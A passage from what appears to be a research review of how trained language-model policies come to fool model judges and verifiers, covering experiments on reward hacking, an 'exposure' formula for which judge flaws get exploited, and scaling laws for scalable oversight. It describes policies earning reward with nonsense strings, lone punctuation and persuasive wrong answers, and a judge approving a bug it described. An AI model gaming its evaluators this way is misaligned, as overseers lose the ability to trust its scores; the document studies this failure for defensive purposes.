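| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with the scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 79.8% | 81.2% |

The small open model looks comparable to o3 in this table because it had learned what GPT-4.1 would accept, not because it had caught up with o3. The policy trained with the scoring judge was much less successful on hard prompts. The two Qwen policies didn't reach Llama's level on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues put down to differences between the starting models.

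### What the reasoning judges had learned

The next table compares eight of the judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard and 0 is chance level. The last column describes how gpt-oss-120b scored the resulting policies.

| Judge | Training | Agreement | Policies' gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | scores only | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
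| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | scores only | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning | reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | distillation, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, low effort (43 tokens) | distillation, then reinforcement learning | 79.9 | worst of the three effort levels |
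| 8B, medium effort (200 tokens) | distillation, then reinforcement learning | 86.0 | better than low effort |
| 8B, high effort (982 tokens) | distillation, then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | kept rising |

Effort here means the average length of the judge's reasoning in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers produced the three effort levels by distilling reasoning of different lengths from gpt-oss-120b. More reasoning improved agreement and led to policies with higher gold-standard scores.

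Agreement on ordinary answers doesn't explain these outcomes, though. Only the distilled 4-billion-parameter judge led to policies that gpt-oss-120b kept scoring highly, yet it agreed with the gold standard slightly less than the 8-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning alone, and clearly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics. Liu and colleagues conclude that learning from the gold standard's reasoning was essential.

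A less flattering explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b, the gold standard, may also pick up its weaknesses, so text that gets past the small judge also gets past the large one. Policies would then have exploited judges trained in other ways too, but gpt-oss-120b could detect the exploitation because those judges had different weaknesses. The experiment doesn't prove this, and the success against GPT-4.1 suggests that many models share some of these weaknesses.

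This explanation also changes what the effort comparison means. Liu and colleagues write that more reasoning by the judge produced stronger policies, but "stronger" means a higher score from a judge that at least one of these policies had learned to mislead. A policy trained with a low-effort judge may give answers that are no worse for the user, and any problems with them are at least more likely to show up in the gold-standard scores.

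The smallest judges did less well. Policies trained against a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a higher peak gold-standard score than policies trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size, and their scores then declined by less. Reasoning judges used without extra training improved the policies very little.

### Why a large lead didn't protect the judge

Llama 3.1 8B is far less capable than gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and before training it would have had little chance of misleading either. During training, it made over a million scored attempts to convince a judge, while the judge stayed frozen. The judges were ahead of the policy by any measure taken before training, but this did not protect them. With that much feedback, a policy can become very good at the narrow skill of getting past a judge while remaining behind it in everything else.

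A strong judge might still make this kind of text harder to discover. The Llama policy found it while training against judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the researchers showed its answers to the larger models only afterwards. This experiment therefore doesn't show whether the same policy would have found it by training directly against gpt-oss-120b. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using gpt-oss-120b as the training judge reduced exploitation, but the policy still found errors, and the tasks and scoring were different.

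### Better scores on fixed tests

The evidence that reasoning helps judges looks strong on fixed tests. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Reasoning raised accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points and usually took less than twice the computation. Showing the 4-billion-parameter judge seven worked examples instead raised its accuracy by 4.5 points and took about eight times the computation.

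Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge more consistent. The researchers tested six changes, such as swapping the order of the answers, claiming that 90% of people preferred one, attaching a famous name to one, or making the worse answer longer. On average, the judge kept its verdict about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without. The largest improvement, from 74% to 83%, came when the worse answer was made longer. But even with reasoning, the 0.6-billion-parameter judge chose correctly less than half the time on the difficult chat and safety questions. On safety questions, a detailed rubric helped the two larger judges more than reasoning did.

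Raychev and colleagues also found that reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on fixed story pairs. But when they used the judges for training, policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average difference across all eight was 126 Elo points. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges also lost less between their peak and the end of training, 60 points compared with 130 for those trained with reasoning judges. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold-standard rating fell from 803 to 501 while the judge's own rating of it continued to rise.

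More accurate versions of the same judge didn't always produce better policies either. The researchers saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. A version with 79% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82%.

Liu and colleagues, by contrast, got higher gold-standard scores with reasoning judges. Two differences between the studies may explain this. First, Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and Liu and colleagues' judges also failed when trained that way. Second, Liu and colleagues used a gold standard that reasons, and the judges that copied its reasoning did best, while Raychev and colleagues used one that gives its verdict directly, and the judges that did the same usually did better. Both results would follow if a policy scores best when its judge reaches verdicts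 in the same way as the gold standard. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it.

Other evidence also suggests caution about their ranking. A larger Qwen model compared stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred those from the policies trained with non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one of the two settings compared, 94% of the higher-rated policy's stories began with the same line. The gold standard evidently didn't lower its ratings much for this, though a human reader might well have.

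### Accurate verifiers that failed in training

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied an easier case, in which the judge can see the correct answer. This kind of judge, often called a verifier, only has to decide whether the policy's answer to a maths problem matches the answer key.

Simple programs can check answers against a key, and more than 99% of the answers they accept are correct. But they also reject many correct answers because of their form, such as "180 minutes" when the key has "3 hours". The programs missed about 14% of correct answers on average, and more when stronger models wrote the answers. A judge can therefore become less accurate as the policy becomes more capable, even without persuasion.

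Huang and colleagues therefore added a small language model to recheck the answers that the program rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter verifier averaged 57.3% on six sets of maths problems, compared with 55.0% when trained with the program alone. They then trained the verifier further to check answers. On a fixed test of answers the program had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

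Training with this more accurate verifier went well for about 450 rounds, after which the reward surged and real performance collapsed. The policy had learned to output a single punctuation mark or a long string of nonsense, which the verifier accepted. Even the best checkpoint from this run averaged only 55.6%, less than with the original verifier.

The paper then reports tests of many verifiers on 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. Larger models usually accepted fewer of them, but there were exceptions. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 1.2% on average, while a mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0% on average and 38% of one kind. xVerify, a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier that is trained specifically for this task and outputs a verdict directly, accepted at most 0.4% of any of the six kinds in the paper's main results. A 3-billion-parameter version also remained reliable in policy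 training, where its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a policy has more opportunity to influence a verifier that writes out its reasoning, because a misleading answer can steer that reasoning before the verdict. Consistent with this, Hwang and colleagues found that one judge worked persuasive claims into its own justification. As a defence, a judge can commit to its own answer before it reads the policy's, an approach Wang credits to Zhou.

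### Which weaknesses a policy finds

The off-the-shelf verifier posed a puzzle. It accepted many of the same empty answers in tests, yet the policy never exploited it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the flaw × judge's false positive rate for that flaw.

Exposure is the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards the flaw. Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step and 4% of them are a lone opening bracket. The specially trained verifier accepted such an answer on 63% of problems, so the exposure would be about 6.5. The off-the-shelf verifier accepted it on 13%, which gives an exposure of about 1.3. In the main experiments, no policy learned to exploit a flaw with an exposure below 1.92.

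Lyu and colleagues tested the idea with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges. Before the main training, they taught the policy to produce 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answers at different rates. The policy learned to exploit a flaw in 12 of 36 runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest false positive rate in only 6. A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. The specially trained verifier was more accurate than the off-the-shelf one on the policy's ordinary answers (98% against 93%), but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs, compared with one of three for the off-the-shelf verifier.

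The starting rates were artificial, which limits what these runs show about ordinary training. Without the special preparation, only 19 of about 175,000 answers contained any of the 14 flaws, and no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Some newer judges also reject answers with nearly all of these flaws. Qwen3.6 35B accepted essentially one of the 14 test answers, and Qwen3.8 27B accepted each of them on at most 1.5% of problems. Neither result is much evidence about fluent answers like those in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

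Exposure depends on both models, but it doesn't measure the capability gap between them. A policy much more capable than its judge may never produce the flaw that the judge would reward, while a weaker policy may produce it often because of its earlier training. Once a policy has begun to exploit one flaw, the judge's error rates matter more. In several runs, a different flaw later became dominant, and in each case the judge accepted it more often than the first.

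Problem difficulty also mattered. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Under GRPO, an accepted answer earns a larger advantage when few others in its group are accepted. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and about 65% of answers to easy ones, so each accepted trick earned an advantage about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems. A policy that can already solve most of its problems gains less from misleading the judge, however weak the judge is.

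## Whether the gap or the judge's own ability sets the damage

Most training experiments change only the judge, so they can't show whether the damage depends on the capability gap or on the judge's own ability. Kenton and colleagues, for example, weakened the judge but didn't vary the policy. Gao and colleagues varied both, but compared only two policy sizes.

### A formula for oversight

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives the gap hypothesis its most explicit mathematical form. Scalable oversight covers methods for a weaker model or a person to supervise a stronger model. The researchers treated it as games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past the overseer. In a debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the opponent. The researchers had many pairs of models play each game and converted the win rates into Elo ratings.

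An Elo rating summarises a player's results against other players, and only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. The overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400)).

The overseer wins half the time when the two ratings are equal, 24% of the time when its opponent is 200 points ahead, and 9% of the time when its opponent is 400 points ahead.

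These ratings measure skill at one particular game, and each model has one rating as overseer and another as opponent. To link them to general ability, Engels and colleagues use scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume that a graph of game skill against general ability has three straight segments. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, so a small improvement in general ability doesn't raise its skill. Above that level, skill rises in a straight line with general ability. Eventually it levels off because there is nothing left to gain, just as two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw. They found roughly this shape in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

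In the middle piece, the difference between the two game ratings is

overseer's rating − opponent's rating = constant + (m × overseer's general ability) − (n × opponent's general ability),

where m and n are the slopes, meaning the game points that a model gains per point of general ability. Suppose both slopes are 0.5 and the constant is zero. An overseer with a general rating of 1,200 faces an opponent with 1,400. The general gap of 200 points becomes a game gap of 100 points, and the overseer wins 36% of the time. If both models improve by 100 points, its chances stay the same. That is the gap hypothesis in its pure form.

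If n is zero, however, the opponent's ability drops out of the equation and only the overseer's own ability matters. The formula can therefore represent either hypothesis, and the measured slopes show which one fits.

In debates on questions from TruthfulQA, the judges' ratings rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Two of the three other question sets gave a similar result, and on the third neither rating changed much. But the same model argued both sides of each debate, so a stronger debater improved the case for the right answer as well as the case for the wrong one. A policy that presents only its own answer faces no opposing case, so its rating could rise more steeply with general ability.

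Engels and colleagues estimate that at a gap of 400 general points, oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge that picked a side at random. Even this estimate assumes a favourable arrangement. It uses nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, with whichever number of steps gave the best result. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because the weakest and strongest models in the experiments were only 274 points apart. The debaters were only prompted and had not learned from a judge's mistakes.

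### Varying both models

The same algebra shows what a training experiment has to measure. Suppose that, over some range of ability,

damage = a − (b × judge's ability) + (c × policy's ability).

If the gap sets the damage, c equals b, because strengthening the policy does as much harm as weakening the judge by the same amount. If only the judge's own ability matters, c is zero. Since b is positive in both cases, an experiment has to measure c to tell them apart, which requires varying the policy as well as the judge.

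Wang ran an experiment of this kind on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths word problems. The two policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After brief training on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Four of them judged both policies, three judged only the 0.5B policy, and one judged only the 1.5B policy. Each of the 12 combinations of policy and judge had two to four training runs.

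The judges saw no reference answers and replied yes or no without written reasoning. The reward rose with the probability the judge gave "yes" over "no". At each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of eight problems, and GRPO updated it. Training lasted 150 to 250 steps.

Wang measures the capability gap before training as

gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy),

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A positive gap means that the judge is ahead. For the 3B Qwen judge and the 0.5B policy, the AUC is 0.844 and the accuracy 0.33, so the gap is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. This compares skill at judging with skill at solving, which aren't the same thing. A comparison of solving skill on both sides would be cleaner, but Wang recorded it for only two of the judges.

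To measure the damage, Wang set each judge's threshold before training so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. The false positive rate at that threshold is the starting point, and the fooled fraction shows how far training moves it towards 100%:

fooled fraction = (current false positive rate − starting rate) ÷ (1 − starting rate).

If a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers at first and 65% later, the fooled fraction is 0.5. Onset measures speed and is the first step at which the fooled fraction reaches 0.5 and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau, which measures depth, is the fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150.

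### The two planned comparisons

Before training any policy against the 3B judge, Wang picked two pairs of policy-judge combinations to compare. In each pair, the judge with the larger lead over its policy is also the less accurate one, so the two accounts predict different results.

| Pair | Policy | Qwen2.5 judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
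| A | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, onset came sooner in the upper row, where the judge had the larger lead, so a larger lead did not protect the judge. In pair A, the policy fooled the judge with the larger lead 3.5 times sooner and about twice as deeply. Measuring the lead by parameter count gives the same order.

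The figure of 3.5 is probably too high. The 7B judge's fooled fraction levelled off just below 0.5, so whether and when a run crossed 0.5 depended partly on chance, and one of the four runs never did. With a threshold of 0.3, onset came at step 17 for the 3B judge and step 45 for the 7B judge, a ratio of 2.6. Measuring training by the policy's KL divergence instead of by steps gives a ratio of 2.3. Wang added these alternative measures after seeing the main results, but they show an effect in the same direction as the planned measure.

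### Changing only the policy

In both pairs, the judge and the policy change together. The four judges that faced both policies give a more direct estimate of c. Each cell below lists the value for the 0.5B policy first, then the value for the 1.5B policy.

| Judge | Starting false positive rate | Onset at the 0.3 threshold (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.45, 0.56 | 14, 17 | 0.98, 0.97 |
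| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.27, 0.36 | 17, 23 | 0.82, 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.16, 0.22 | 49, 45 | 0.37, 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.45, 0.54 | 19, 34 | 0.83, 0.80 |

Replacing the 0.5B policy with the 1.5B policy cuts the judge's lead by 1.3 to 1.5 on Wang's scale, more than the difference within either planned pair. If the gap sets the damage, onset should come earlier and the plateau should be higher with the 1.5B policy. With three of the four judges, onset came later and the plateau was lower. The 7B judge seemed to be an exception, but the program that checked the final answers had marked some correct answers as wrong, mostly those of the 1.5B policy. After a correction, the two policies' plateaus were the same with that judge.

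A stronger policy's mistakes tend to come from harder problems, which could distort this comparison, so Wang looked separately at 324 problems that both policies had answered wrongly in every sample before training. On those problems, the two policies had the same plateau with the 1.5B judge, and the larger policy had a lower one with the 3B judge (0.66 against 0.83) and the 7B judge (0.34 against 0.37). These results give no evidence that the more capable policy was better at exploiting its judge.

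Before any training, every judge accepted a larger share of the 1.5B policy's wrong answers, by 6 to 11 percentage points (see the column of starting rates). The fooled fraction excludes this difference because it counts only what training adds. So the policy's ability affected how many wrong answers the judge accepted at the start, but it had no consistent effect on the later damage.

Experiments without training suggest that this initial effect can become very large. *Variation in Verification* used 15 models with at least 2 billion parameters as both solvers and judges, and tested every pairing. To keep the comparison fair, it included only problems that every solver had answered incorrectly at least once. The Qwen2.5 72B judge accepted 32% of the wrong maths answers written by Llama 3.1 8B and 83% of those written by Qwen3 32B. The pattern held for nearly all judges, and also for knowledge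 questions and reasoning in plain language.

The judge's own ability also mattered in that grid, where models that solved more problems were generally more accurate judges, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. As judges got better at solving, their accuracy on hard maths problems levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the answers came from strong solvers, GPT-4o was little better as a filter than a 7-billion-parameter model. In these tests, b and c both seem to be above zero, and c seems large enough to cancel much of the benefit of a better judge.

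In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, the relationship between a judge's ability and its false positive rate also varied with how similar the two models were. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers, and of wrong answers from other models in the same family, but a slightly smaller share of those from other families. Neither account predicts the result for models judging their own answers. The gap in overall ability between a model and itself is zero, so on the gap account the false positive rate should be about the same for weak and strong models. On the judge account, it should fall as models improve.

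That result doesn't follow from either account. The paper attributes it to models favouring solutions that resemble their own reasoning. A strong model also corrects many of its mistakes while solving a problem, so those that remain are ones it has already missed once. For a developer who uses an earlier version of a model to judge its successor, the relationship between the two may matter as much as the difference in ability.

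### How far accuracy predicts the damage

Across Wang's 12 combinations, the rank correlation between the judge's AUC and the plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. A value of −1 would mean that a more accurate judge always had a lower plateau. The correlation between the capability gap and the plateau was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero.

Larger judges did better within each family. With the 0.5B policy, the plateau fell from 0.98 to 0.82 to 0.37 as the Qwen judge grew from 1.5 to 3 to 7 billion parameters. It fell from 0.83 to 0.67 for Llama and from 0.99 to 0.85 for OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Judges of similar size from different families were much less alike:

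| Judge, with the 0.5B policy | AUC before training | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 |

The AUC puts these three in the right order, but it predicts the damage only roughly. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B differ by only 0.013 in AUC but by 0.18 in plateau. Llama 3.1 8B and the 3B Qwen judge have almost identical AUCs, but the policy fooled the Qwen judge more (0.82 against 0.67). An AUC measured on the policy's original answers is weak evidence of how well a judge can assess the answers that training will later favour.

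Wang also ran a blind test of whether another measurement could predict the plateau better than the AUC. Wang chose the measurement using the first eight combinations and recorded its predictions before training against three new judges. It ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while the AUC ranked all three correctly. With only three judges, though, a random ranking would be fully correct one time in six.

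Belonging to the same model family as the policy doesn't explain the differences between judges here. Both policies were Qwen models, so the results on similarity would suggest that Qwen judges were easier to fool. But the 7B Qwen judge was the hardest to fool.

Even that judge did badly in practical terms. It accepted 16% to 22% of wrong answers at the start and about half by the end. The other judges ended up accepting between 76% and 99%.

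### A control with perfect rewards

The judges accepted more and more answers during training, but average held-out accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any combination. It fell sharply with the weakest judges. After 150 steps, the 0.5B policy had dropped from 33% to 9% with the 1.5B Qwen judge and to 2% with the 1B OLMo-2 judge.

To test whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with rewards from the answer key. The 1.5B policy then gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, so the judges' rewards had kept it from improving. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance. The training apparently taught this policy little even with perfect rewards, so its flat accuracy under the better judges is not evidence against them.

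A policy's training accuracy can rise without much learning, because its training answers are sampled randomly and sampling sometimes picks less likely continuations. When the 0.5B policy trained with the 7B judge, the accuracy of its training answers rose from 23% to 47%. In the combinations that Wang checked at step 50, the policies had mostly become more consistent, giving their preferred answers more often, while the accuracy of those preferred answers had hardly changed. The same happened early in the runs with perfect rewards.

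The control also leaves some doubt about the comparison between the two policies. Both could earn more reward honestly by giving their preferred answers more consistently, but with perfect rewards only the 1.5B policy clearly learned to solve more problems. A more capable policy might be better at persuasion and need it less. If these effects roughly cancelled out, c would look like zero in Wang's results even though persuasive ability mattered.

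### What twelve combinations can't settle

Wang doesn't claim to have formally separated the two accounts. For any one policy, the capability gap is the logit of the judge's AUC minus a constant, so the gap and the AUC rank the judges identically. The two rankings can differ only when combinations with the 0.5B policy are compared with those with the 1.5B policy. All the statistical evidence for distinguishing the accounts therefore comes from the contrast between two policies.

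For the plateau, the correlations with AUC and with the gap differ by −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. For onset, the correlations are 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and neither is clearly different from zero. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the combinations as independent when many share a judge or a policy. The planned pairs are evidence against the gap explanation, but there are only two, with a few runs each.

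A larger problem is that Kenton and colleagues' claim concerns judges weaker than the policy, while the judge was at least as big as the policy in 11 of Wang's 12 combinations. For the twelfth, Wang first tried a 0.5B judge with the 1.5B policy, but the judge's AUC was 0.58, below the experiment's minimum of 0.60. Wang replaced it with Qwen3 0.6B, which has about 40% of the policy's parameters. That judge solved 58.5% of the held-out problems and the policy solved 61%, so there was practically no gap in solving skill to test.

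The policy fooled this judge about as quickly as it fooled the 1.5B Qwen judge, reaching the 0.3 threshold at step 18 instead of step 17. Both plateaus were close to 1, so a smaller judge could not have done noticeably worse. A comparison with Llama 3.2 3B supports the gap account more. The two judges had nearly the same AUC on the 1.5B policy's answers (0.70), yet the policy fooled the smaller one much more deeply and did so earlier, at step 18 instead of step 34. But these judges also come from different families, and family made a large difference elsewhere in the experiment.

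Wang's models were small by 2026 standards, the task was primary-school arithmetic, and the judges gave verdicts without reasoning. Liu and colleagues' results with reasoning judges show that the type of judge can change the outcome completely. A capable policy might also find arguments that no 1.5B model could write. Wang's evidence suggests that a large capability lead over the policy doesn't protect an inaccurate judge, at least in this setting. It is much weaker evidence that a judge would be safe with a policy far more capable than itself.

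### How the policy matters even without a gap effect

A policy learns to exploit an error only if it produces that error often enough and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate exposure by multiplying the rate at which the policy produces an error by the rate at which the judge accepts it. In six runs separate from their main ones, they taught the policy two flaws, one that it produced more often and another that the judge accepted more often. The flaw with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. In four of them it was the flaw that the policy produced more often, and in two it was the flaw that the judge accepted more often.

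The timing also depended on both models. Across the main runs, doubling a flaw's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before the policy began to exploit it. In two runs, the researchers automatically rejected the flaw that the policy had exploited first, but the policy began to exploit another flaw only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

A rough calculation along these lines may explain why the judge mattered more than the policy in Wang's experiment. The policy wrote 64 answers per step. Early in training with the 3B Qwen judge, the 0.5B policy got about 24% right, and the judge accepted about 27% of the 49 wrong answers, or 13. The 1.5B policy got about 51% right, and the judge accepted 36% of the 31 wrong answers, or 11. The larger policy made fewer mistakes, but the judge accepted a larger share of them, so the number of accepted wrong answers was similar.

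| Judge | Accepted wrong answers per step, 0.5B policy | Accepted wrong answers per step, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22 | 18 |

Changing the policy alters the count by about a fifth at most, while changing the judge can almost triple it. Both policies already made many mistakes that their judges accepted, so neither had to discover anything unusual. In that situation, the main thing that varies is the judge's error rate.

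This explains the result only partially. The count treats all wrong answers alike, although a policy learns particular habits, and it doesn't explain why the larger policy took nearly twice as long to fool the Llama judge. Lyu and colleagues also studied a different problem, with artificial flaws and judges that could see the correct answer. Still, their results suggest that it may be more useful to ask what kinds of wrong answer the policy produces, and how often, than how far it is ahead of the judge.

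A policy's ability determines which answers it can produce. If only a strong policy can write a certain kind of misleading proof, weaker policies never expose the judge to it, however readily the judge would accept it. The damage could then stay flat as policies improve and rise suddenly once they can produce such proofs.

### Thresholds in the policy's ability

Earlier work on simpler systems also found sudden changes of this kind. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in simulations of road traffic, epidemic response and insulin dosing, and in an Atari game. The agents were small neural networks that chose actions and didn't use language, and their rewards came from formulas instead of judges. The researchers wrote nine flawed reward formulas and compared each with a formula for what they wanted. They varied the size of the agents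 by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

With five of the nine flawed formulas, larger agents scored higher on the flawed measure but worse on the true one. In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped abruptly once agents reached a certain size. For example, one agent controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars, although the real aim was to shorten journeys. Smaller agents merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger agents stopped the car on the slip road. Average speed then rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to brake, but the waiting car never finished its journey.

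The formula had the same flaw for every agent, so the change came entirely from the agents. In the earlier equation, c was close to zero below the threshold and large around it. Wang points out that an experiment with two small policies could easily miss such a jump.

Greater ability can also reduce reward hacking. *SpecBench* (2026) tests coding agents on long programming tasks and compares their scores on visible tests, which they can optimise for, with their scores on held-out tests. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. Models that were stronger on a general knowledge benchmark did much better than weaker ones on the held-out tests, so the difference between their two scores was smaller, though it wasn't zero even for the strongest.

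The two results are compatible because honest work can earn the maximum reward in only one of the settings. A program that fully meets its specification also passes the visible tests, so an agent that can write one gains nothing by cheating. In the traffic simulation, the flawed formula gave a higher reward for blocking the car than for letting it merge, and more capable agents were better at discovering this.

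A model judge can resemble either case. A policy gains little from persuading the judge on problems it can solve, but persuasion is the only way to get the reward on problems it can't solve, so any extra writing skill goes into persuasion.

Testing this would require more than two policies, some of them well ahead of every judge in both solving and judging, and problems of several levels of difficulty. Wang also recommends using a judge smaller than the policy but from the same family, to separate the effects of size and family. At the scale of the existing experiment, this would take little compute, since each new combination took 2.5 to 4.4 hours on a single data-centre GPU. Covering the range of ability in which a threshold might appear would take far more.

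## Whether better judges are fooled only by subtler errors

Within each model family, Wang's larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers than the smaller ones, but that doesn't mean the errors they missed were subtler. A better judge may miss only the mistakes that developers would also struggle to notice.

The claim that better judges are fooled only by subtler errors has three parts, which experiments can test separately. First, the errors that get past a strong judge should be harder to spot than those that get past a weak one. Second, answers that fool a strong judge should also fool weaker judges, though answers that fool a weak judge need not fool a stronger one. Third, strong and weak judges should share blind spots, so a second opinion from a weaker judge would be pointless.

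### How visible the accepted mistakes are

Mistakes become subtler as the model that writes them improves. In *Variation in Verification*, a language model checked solutions for surface errors, such as steps that contradict each other, and found fewer as the solvers got stronger. Strong solvers tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. This helps explain why judges accept more of the wrong answers that strong solvers write. The finding doesn't show that a better judge, reading answers from the same solver, misses only subtler mistakes.

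Wang's experiment trained the same two policies against judges of different sizes, so the errors that fooled each judge can be compared. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The 1.5B policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. The 7B Qwen judge, the hardest to fool in the experiment, accepted this answer with a score of 0.82. Anyone who repeats the addition can see the mistake. The 3B judge accepted an equally plain error in an answer that gave 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550 instead of 5,500 and also got the name of a city wrong.

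To see how typical such slips were, Wang had a language model sort accepted wrong answers by their first error. The table covers 40 answers for each Qwen2.5 judge, 20 from each policy.

| Judge | Wrong arithmetic | Misread quantity | Wrong plan | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 10 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 3B | 12 | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| 7B | 9 | 6 | 15 | 10 |

Wrong arithmetic doesn't become rarer further down the table, though it should if better judges missed only subtle errors. Most of the 7B judge's "other" answers weren't clear mistakes. Five were correct answers that the marking program had misread, and three followed a reasonable reading of the problem that differed from the answer key. Of this judge's 30 answers in the remaining three columns, 30% contained wrong arithmetic, compared with 25% for the smallest judge.

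The samples are small, and the categories are a poor guide to how hard each error was to spot. These policies were also weak solvers, and a judge can only miss the kinds of mistake that its policy makes. A stronger policy might have made subtler errors, and the 7B judge might have missed those as well.

Even a frontier model can approve an error that it has located and described. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge short Python programs written by Claude Sonnet 5. Neither model learned from the scores. Sonnet wrote eight programs in each of 12 rounds. The two with the best combined score from the judge and visible tests became the starting point for the next round. Hidden tests checked which programs worked.

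One task was to merge number intervals that touch. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The winning program also merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the one from 3 to 4, which don't touch. In its explanation, the judge quoted the faulty line, described its effect accurately and gave it as a reason for full marks.

When Gozel used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, only 4 of 96 programs received high scores but failed. Haiku also solved the task in three out of three attempts, while Opus, the stronger judge, did so in one out of three. The program's error came from a misreading of the task that Opus shared, so the error looked like a correct solution. With one task and so few attempts, the result shows that a stronger judge can be fooled more often than a weaker one, but not how common this is.

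### Errors that became more convincing

Zhou studied models trained on their own verdicts. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems and judged them without a reference answer. Training then made the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. After two rounds, Zhou compared the models' verdicts on separate test problems with an answer key.

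For the 4B model, acceptance on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. In longer, five-round runs, acceptance stayed around 0.9 and accuracy did not clearly improve.

Accuracy was this low because the policy had to return its final answer and working as JSON, with its reasoning mode switched off. The same 4B model solves 93% of these problems when it can reason first. Zhou chose this format because acceptance can't exceed accuracy by much when the policy is usually right.

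When the policies could reason before answering, they got 76% to 88% right, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 percentage points after training. This small gap doesn't mean the judge was better at rejecting wrong answers. In one of these settings, the 4B model still accepted 54% of its wrong answers after training, but there were far fewer of them.

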